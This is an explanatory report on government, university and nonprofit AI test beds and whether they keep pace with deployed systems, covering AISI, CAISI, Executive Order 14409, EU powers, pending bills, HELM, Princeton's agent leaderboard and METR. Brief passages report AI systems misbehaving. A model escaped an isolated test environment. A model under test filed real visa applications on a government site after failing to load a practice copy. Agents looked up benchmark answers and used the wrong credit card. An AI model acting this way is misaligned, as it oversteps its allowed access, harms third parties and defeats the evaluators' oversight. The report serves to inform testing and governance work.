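# AI test beds as a way to govern AI: can testing facilities keep pace with deployed systems?

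## What is an AI test bed, and what is it for?

An AI test bed is a permanent facility where people try out artificial intelligence systems under controlled conditions. It has computers, a stock of test tasks, staff who know how to run them, and rules about who may see what. Governments took an interest in such facilities because the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) also did most of the evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do or tends to do. When the UK founded its testing institute in November 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and outsiders could not verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). A government need not take the developer's word if someone else runs the test bed. Keeping pace is difficult, though,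 because developers change their products every few weeks and a careful test takes time.

American law and draft law define a test bed in nearly the same way. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined it as a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" (Federal Register, 2023). A bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), keeps those words and adds that the facility may be virtual. The bill also provides for classified test beds, which fit awkwardly with the word "transparent" in its definition.

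The term covers very different facilities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports Mcity 2.0, a test bed for self-driving cars and drones at the University of Michigan. In July, the US standards agency NIST opened a test bed for running AI models on questions that their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026).

### Four things that are not test beds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AfroBench, for example, tests language models in African languages. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark, and a test bed may run dozens. Organisations short of time or money rely on benchmarks to choose AI products, but NIST has cautioned that benchmarks do not suit every need, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

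An audit looks at how an organisation built and runs its system as well as what the system does. For example, in the prototype from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026), the auditor works out who is responsible for what at each stage, interviews each of those people, rates the system against a table of good practice, and writes a report on a template borrowed from business accounting.

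Test beds often contain an isolated environment, a computer set-up that separates the system under test from the outside world. The National Interest (2026) discussed a case in which a model escaped from one at OpenAI. Engineers usually call this kind of environment a sandbox, which can be confused with a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement under which a firm tries out a product with a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (2026) describes a platform that is mainly the engineers' kind. It is software on which companies and universities can experiment with AI, with approval steps and logging built in.

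### The model and the product

A test bed often tests a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, but people use a deployed system, which combines the model with its instructions, tools, filters and updates. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that this system is in turn surrounded by human operators, data pipelines and physical equipment. Good test results often fail to carry over to these surroundings.

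*Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022), by the policy researcher Tina Huang, describes an earlier study of medical devices that use AI to detect a collapsed lung and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The same software was highly accurate at one hospital site but did worse at a second because the patients there were different.

In *The need for a socio-technical systems testbed*, written to NIST on behalf of a network of American universities, Szajnfarber and Verma treat this as a reason to redesign the test bed. They argue that testing the model alone misses behaviour that comes from chance variation in its outputs and from many people and systems interacting over time. Nobody can experiment on a whole society, so the test bed has to reproduce the important behaviour on a smaller scale, where it can be measured. Earthquake engineers already do something similar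 when they shake a real building joint while a computer simulates the rest of the building and feeds the forces back. Researchers don't yet know what the AI equivalent of the joint would be. Szajnfarber and Verma present this as an open problem and ask, for instance, how many users a test needs before it behaves like a social network with billions.

Testing before release can catch a fault before it harms anyone and while the developer can still fix it, but the product may be unfinished and has no real users. After release, testers can examine the product people actually use, along with data on how they use it and reports of what has gone wrong. By then any fix comes late, and the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot undo the release. The UK government planned from the start to test both before and after release, especially for effects on society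 such as manipulation and bias.

### What testing can do for governance

The most modest use of a test bed is to inform officials. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, while government is trying to catch up. The British institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise", and its founders hoped that evaluations would act as an early warning system. Such warnings can be kept secret. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in the United States in June 2026, security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. Developers who take part then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

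Testing can also find faults so that they can be fixed. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see where it fails. The British plans included attacking complete systems and closely examining individual safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

A third use of test beds is to work out how to measure the properties that rules require. A rule that an AI system must be "reliable" has little force until people settle how to measure reliability. The purpose of the *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill, is to support this work, and it lists eight properties that need measurement standards, from reliability and security to the limits within which a system should operate. The vocabulary is also unsettled. When NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August,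 it asked the public to comment on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" mean.

Last, passing a test can be a condition of release. Most governments have held back from requiring this. The UK government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". The Young–Cantwell bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party (some allow either).

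These uses make different demands on a tester, roughly as follows.

| Use | Access | Time | Legal power | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform officials | The model, preferably before release | Days or weeks | None, while developers cooperate | None; a private briefing will do |
| Find faults | The system with its safeguards, often the model's inner workings too | Enough to test, wait for the repair and test again | None, if the developer is willing to repair | Can wait until after the repair |
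| Supply measurements | Many systems, on equal terms | Years | None | Methods and results, so that others can repeat the work |
| Act as a gate | The exact version going on sale | A fixed period before release | Power to demand access and to block release | Criteria and verdicts, so that firms can contest them |

A test bed that suits one purpose may suit another badly. Secrecy does little harm to a briefing for ministers, but it ruins a measurement standard because outsiders can't repeat the test. This is the main objection in the critique of the American order. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

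Independence matters in every row of the table, and it requires more than taking part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. The paper examines a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

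### Where the idea came from

In January 2021, Congress allowed publicly funded AI research institutes to spend money on test beds that let users evaluate systems "prior to deployment", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A year later, Huang proposed that NIST run a test bed for AI that the government buys and uses to serve citizens, from simple rule-based programs to systems that learn from data. An agency would submit each model with information about its purpose, its makers, its training data and the people it affects. A team including engineers, lawyers and anthropologists would then decide how to test each model, because Huang thought no single set of measures could fit every use. The testing would produce a "report card" giving the methods, the results, the ways the model might fail, and advice on how to monitor it in use.

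Huang's proposal did not concern frontier models, and it gave the government easy access to systems because a buyer can ask to inspect what it is buying. Both things changed quickly. In August 2022 Congress passed a law saying that NIST's director "may" build AI test beds. The *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), which Senator Ben Ray Luján and four colleagues introduced in October 2023, would have changed "may" to "shall". It would also have involved the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have the computers and the weapons expertise, and allowed a classified test bed for studying misuse. In *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing*, the sponsors argued for the bill by citing inaccurate or biased outputs and attack or misuse by adversaries.

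President Biden signed his executive order the same day. It directed the Energy Department to plan test beds that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI abilities, meaning abilities that AI systems might soon have. It also required companies to report the results of their own red-team tests to the government.

CDO Magazine (2025) reported that the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but stalled before a floor vote. In May 2025 the senators introduced a smaller version, which would create a pilot programme covering only systems that federal agencies use. It would allow about 21 months after enactment for a measurement strategy and two years for the test beds. In July 2026 PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* page still listed the bill as "introduced".

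In the meantime, test beds existed across various agencies. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, keeps an inventory of them, last updated in March 2024, and asks readers to report any that are missing. But the testing of frontier models developed in national institutes instead. The UK set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart at NIST is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to an international network whose ten members have run joint tests and have varying legal powers.

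### The disagreement

Supporters say that without outside testing the public has only the developers' claims. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025) that companies and agencies are using AI where the stakes are high "without independent oversight or clear standards". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) claims less, saying that third-party evaluation can help validate what developers say, guide buyers and raise public trust.

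The milder claim is easier to defend, because outside testing is not the only check. Journalists and users find faults too. In 2018 journalists reported that an Amazon hiring program had marked down applications containing the word "women". But nobody outside a company can find a fault by chance in a model before its release, when a warning about dangerous abilities is most useful.

One group of critics worries about delay. Putting an assessor between the developer and the deciding agency takes time and money, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes in its proposal for outside assessors, and a month is a long time in this market. American policy treats such delay as a strategic disadvantage. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews, describes a race for "global dominance". But the plan also lists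 removing red tape and building "an AI evaluations ecosystem" under the same heading, which makes sense if the evaluations are voluntary. The critics' objection has force against required approvals and waiting periods before release, but little against testing a product that is already on sale.

Other critics think testing does too little, and that a late and partial test gives false comfort. Testers accept much of this criticism. The UK government warned in 2023 that evaluations might miss the limits of a system's abilities or fail to show that safeguards work. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST similarly cautioned that scores on a few tasks in its new test bed do not predict performance everywhere, and that publishing them is not an endorsement. How much the objection matters depends on how the results are used. A late and partial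 warning still helps an official who would otherwise have none, but a hospital that relies on a late and partial certificate may well be worse off.

### Three questions about keeping pace

Whether test beds can keep pace with deployed systems is three separate questions, and a test bed could do well on one while failing the other two.

Keeping pace with deployed systems means testing each version in time. The 30 days in the American order come before a model's first release, but a developer can later change the instructions, connect a new tool or loosen a filter. The product then differs from the one the testers saw, even though the model is the same.

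A test result may not hold once a system is in use. The lung software failed at the second hospital even though it had not been updated. Faster testing would not have helped, because the testers needed to try the software on that hospital's patients.

Another question is whether the results reach anyone who can act on them. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how American agencies use the findings. Less is public about the tests under the June order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November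 the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides.

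## Which governments test AI systems, and with what powers?

Government testers mostly get access to frontier models before release because developers allow it. No law in Britain or the United States requires companies to provide that access. The European Union has such a law, but its powers over general-purpose models took full effect only on 2 August 2026. The American position is the least clear, because the federal government has renounced any power to license models, yet at least once in 2026 it stopped a company from releasing its models to foreigners.

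### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI, part of the UK government's technology department, tests the most advanced models to find out what they can do and how people could misuse them. The government gave it £100 million to start, and in 2025 the institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The money pays for researchers and computers but does not give AISI a right to see any model. The leading developers that have let it test their models before release have done so voluntarily.

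In September 2026 this arrangement broke down temporarily. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted its own systems to be secure before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

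On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The often-quoted loss of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its report. The change of policy let the companies share models but did not require them to, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) mentions no model that AISI received as a result.

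A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to any model they sell in Britain, which would cover products like Opus 5.5. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the requirement would not have applied to it. For models that were sold in Britain, the developer would have had to choose between obeying the British law and complying with a White House request.

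### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

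CAISI has gained generous access to models through these agreements, without a statute. It evaluates them before public release, assesses them again afterwards and does research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

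By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The number is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by model or developer, or separate evaluations done before release from those done after. A short check could also count the same as a month of work.

CAISI also cannot make a developer act on what it finds. NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. Of the four uses of a test bed, CAISI informs officials and finds faults, but it cannot act as a gate.

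### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the government another way to access the same models and put the security agencies in charge of it. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems. For example, it has the Treasury form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The government wants models early because a model that is very good at finding flaws will help whoever has it first, and officials want that to be the defenders.

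The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft allowed up to 90), and the company and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

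Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers a week is still within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. NIST has only a consulting role, although it houses CAISI, the one American body that has done dozens of frontier evaluations. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Any government testing of that model would depend on CAISI's agreements.

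Three agencies share the work of setting the standard, so the order's critics were slightly too harsh in objecting that the NSA's director both sets and applies it. Their objection to the secrecy is still valid.

The order rules out using any of this as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, a developer can therefore refuse to take part and still release its model.

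In practice the government seems to have more leverage than that. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government only made a request about AISI, but Anthropic appears to have complied. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring official approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States has something like a licensing system, with no published criteria and no appeal, even though the order forbids licensing.

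### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of "AI", and NIST promptly retitled its 2017 web page on AI *Super intelligence*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI".

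The accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, during training and in use, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the reported problems.

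None of the four layers gives government testers a role. The accord creates no legal requirement, although its text says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six signatories, while Meta signed the accord but was not among CAISI's five partners in May.

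Within days the administration asked more of developers. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

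No rule backed this demand. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

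Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as part of the accord. Outside auditors may well find things that internal teams miss, but because each company hires its own auditor, the public still has the same reason to want a second opinion.

### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December, three proposals for regulating frontier AI stood out. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

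The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them and has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as a set of duties that grow with the size of the developer. Obernolte's office said these duties included independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, and that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) addressed "catastrophic risk", which it defined as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped the plan to override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, so officials who wanted to block a model would presumably have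 to argue each case on its merits.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up full licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test each model before its public release and before the company's own staff use it, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues describe this as the strongest of the three bills and the only bipartisan one, with Representative Celeste Maloy as its Republican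 backer.

The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress had passed the bill on the day the draft appeared, the delayed measures would have started in mid-2028.

None of the three is law, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. A new Democratic majority may be more willing to act.

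### The European Union

The EU is the only one of these governments with a statutory power to demand access to a frontier model and test it. The European Commission holds this power and exercises it through its AI Office. The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk,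 and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than those of AISI or CAISI, but they apply late. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Developers of the most capable models must do their own testing and keep the office informed. The office's own right to evaluate is mainly useful once a model is on the European market. A recall at that stage works for a model that runs on the company's servers, but not for an open-weight one. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

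The Commission also helps pay for four test beds called Testing and Experimentation Facilities. They opened in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years, and cover manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. A company with a crop-spraying robot or a program that reads scans can try it on a real farm or in a hospital before selling it. This directly addresses the kind of failure seen in the lung software. But the facilities do not test frontier models, and they can't compel anyone to use them.

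Regulatory sandboxes are the EU's third arrangement. A firm agrees a plan with a national authority, which supervises the work for a limited time. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act, although the firm must still pay for any harm it causes. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the firm gets a report that it can use as evidence that its product complies.

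The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes to several of the Act's deadlines in late 2025, so the original dates are a poor guide to which sandboxes are open now. Sandboxes suit small firms with a legal question about a particular product, and a frontier developer would have little reason to apply.

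### The international network

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and run joint tests, such as a 2025 exercise with Kenya.

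The network cannot give one member's testers access to another member's models. Britain and the United States were both founding members, but this made no apparent difference in September, when the White House asked American companies not to give AISI access to their models.

Its Asian members have set up different kinds of institute. Singapore's is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated for the job in 2024. It works on testing methods and has led joint exercises, but has no power over developers. South Korea opened its institute within a state research laboratory the same year, then passed a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law lets the science ministry inspect companies and demand documents from them. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier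 model.

| Body | Access | Power to compel | Power to stop a release | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary, often before release | None | None | None |
| US CAISI | Agreements with five developers, before and after release | None | None | None announced |
| US security agencies under Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None | None; the order rules out licensing | None; the benchmark is classified |
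| EU AI Office | On request, mainly for models on the European market | Yes, with fines | No approval before release, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled | A list of the models that pose the greatest risks, but not test results |
| EU Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Companies bring their products | None | None | None for a customer's results |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Firms apply to join | Only over firms that join | Can suspend the testing | Annual reports; a firm's own report only by agreement |
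| Singapore's institute | Voluntary | None | None | None |

The table leaves out China, which comes closest to requiring AI systems to pass tests before release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A government can therefore make testing compulsory for every chatbot in a large market, but its purposes may be quite different from AISI's.

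### Voluntary or compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it already works when all parties cooperate. CAISI completed its roughly 40 evaluations while Congress was still debating whether models should be evaluated at all. Developers gave it models without safeguards. A law might struggle to specify such models, and a reluctant company could supply them in a useless form. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough for rapid advances in AI, whereas a legal definition of "frontier model" from 2023 would seem outdated today. Supporters of this approach, including the White House, add that compulsory approval would slow down American companies.

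The argument for mandatory testing is that under a voluntary system, outsiders learn least about the models they most need to know about. A company that has found something alarming in its model, or is a few weeks behind a competitor, has a reason to skip testing that a company confident in its model does not. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent evaluations. The coalition complained in the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

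There is little public evidence of companies refusing testers for their own reasons. In the clearest recent failure, AISI lost weeks of access because the US government intervened. This is still a reason not to rely on goodwill, since the arrangement gave AISI no grounds to contest the loss. But it also suggests that Britain's problem lies as much with Washington as with the developers, and that an agreement between the two governments might protect AISI's access better than a British statute.

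The EU's rule largely avoids the objection about delay, because the Commission can demand access to a model without making the developer wait to sell it. People who mainly want to avoid slowing companies down could accept such a rule, but it will seem inadequate to those who mainly fear a model that is dangerous on the day it is released, or inside the company before then. They will prefer something like SAFE.

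A weak law can also be worse than none. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. The risk is real because officials currently get much of their influence from informal pressure, and a statute that spells out what the government may do will probably also limit the government.

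The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If the agency had enough people for three evaluations and five models arrived, developers could legally release two of them untested.

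The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give CAISI $100 million a year, move it out of NIST and put it in charge of a system of private auditors, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private auditors are the right choice. It argues that the auditing industry would have to be built from scratch and that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers could be faster and more independent. SAFE follows this reasoning, while FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private auditors.

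## What do university and independent test beds add?

Anyone with an account can test an AI product already on sale. University groups and nonprofit testers do most of their work this way, without an agreement with the developer. They usually publish what they find, which British and American government testers don't have to do. They also look for failures that would hardly interest a security agency, such as a customer-service agent that charges the wrong credit card. (An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) But these outside groups have trouble sustaining their work. By November 2026, two of the best-known university test beds, at Stanford and Princeton, had stopped adding new models to their rankings.

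### Stanford's HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM, in November 2022, a year before the British institute opened. Developers at the time chose their own tests, so their scores were hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Language models are changing AI*, which introduced the project, said that the field had no "unified standard" and that evaluators were neglecting issues such as fairness and disinformation. HELM's software gives every model the same questions through one interface.

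The first round covered 30 models from 12 organisations in 42 scenarios, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. In the 16 core scenarios, the group measured seven properties, including bias, toxicity and calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies). It spent about $38,000 on commercial providers' fees and used some 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. When the results came out, one of the models, the original GPT-3, was already more than two years old.

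Stanford meant HELM to be a "living" benchmark that it would keep updating, but the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that volunteers look after the software, that the official leaderboards get no new evaluations, and that tests may break as developers change or withdraw their models. Anyone can still run HELM on a new model, but the leaderboards won't give government officials a ready-made comparison of current products.

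Partners can help with the cost of a test bed, at some risk to its independence. Stanford CRFM worked with the company Arabic.AI on *HELM Arabic* (2025), which ranks models on Arabic-language tests. Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* reported that Arabic.AI's own model came first. A company that helps to build a test has an obvious advantage in passing it, though the model may well deserve its rank, and the open method lets competitors rerun the tests.

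### Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a single attempt at a task can take hundreds of steps, which makes it expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing agents at scale. A researcher starts an evaluation with one command, and the software distributes the tasks across hundreds of rented virtual machines, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. Running the tasks in parallel cut the time for one benchmark from potentially weeks to hours.

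The Princeton team and its collaborators made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They spent about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. Testing a model cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing test because it expected a bill of about $20,000. Results came reasonably fast. Princeton researchers posted scores for GPT-5 on 11 September 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released it.

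The logs were at least as informative as the scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, then checked a sample by hand. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A typical web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card number, so the score doesn't help a company decide whether to let an agent handle payments.

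The Princeton team also found from the logs that the official example agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had some of the actual test questions in its instructions. The team had already paid for the runs by then, and threw out the results. It also found that some providers replace the model behind a product name without telling anyone, so a tester can unknowingly publish a score for a model that customers no longer get, even though the product name is the same.

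In the October 2025 paper, the Princeton University team planned to spend the next two years maintaining its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, including testing updated models. By November 2026, the leaderboard listed 26,597 runs and carried a notice that the team had paused adding new models so it could study how reliable agents are. Reliability is arguably the better research question, but a government can't count on a university to do routine testing indefinitely, because academics build careers on new findings and get little credit for testing another model.

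### Tests for a particular workplace

General rankings are a poor guide to whether a product suits a particular farm or newsroom. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should choose their measures together with the people who will use a system, then try it in a series of test beds. They note that food and medicines are tested both before and after they go on sale, and see no reason to treat applied AI differently. They do not support the proposal with a trial.

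Companies often test the same AI product informally and have no way to share what they learn. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* describes a prototype platform that researchers at Tampere University in Finland built to address this waste, with three firms helping to set the requirements. The platform stores approvals and logs as part of the evidence, so a second company can see who allowed an earlier trial, and under what conditions, before relying on its result.

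### METR's time horizons

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is best known for measuring agents' time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

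The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access, find tools that suit the model, restart crashed runs and review any run in which the agent may have cheated. Parallel computing like Princeton's does not shorten most of this work.

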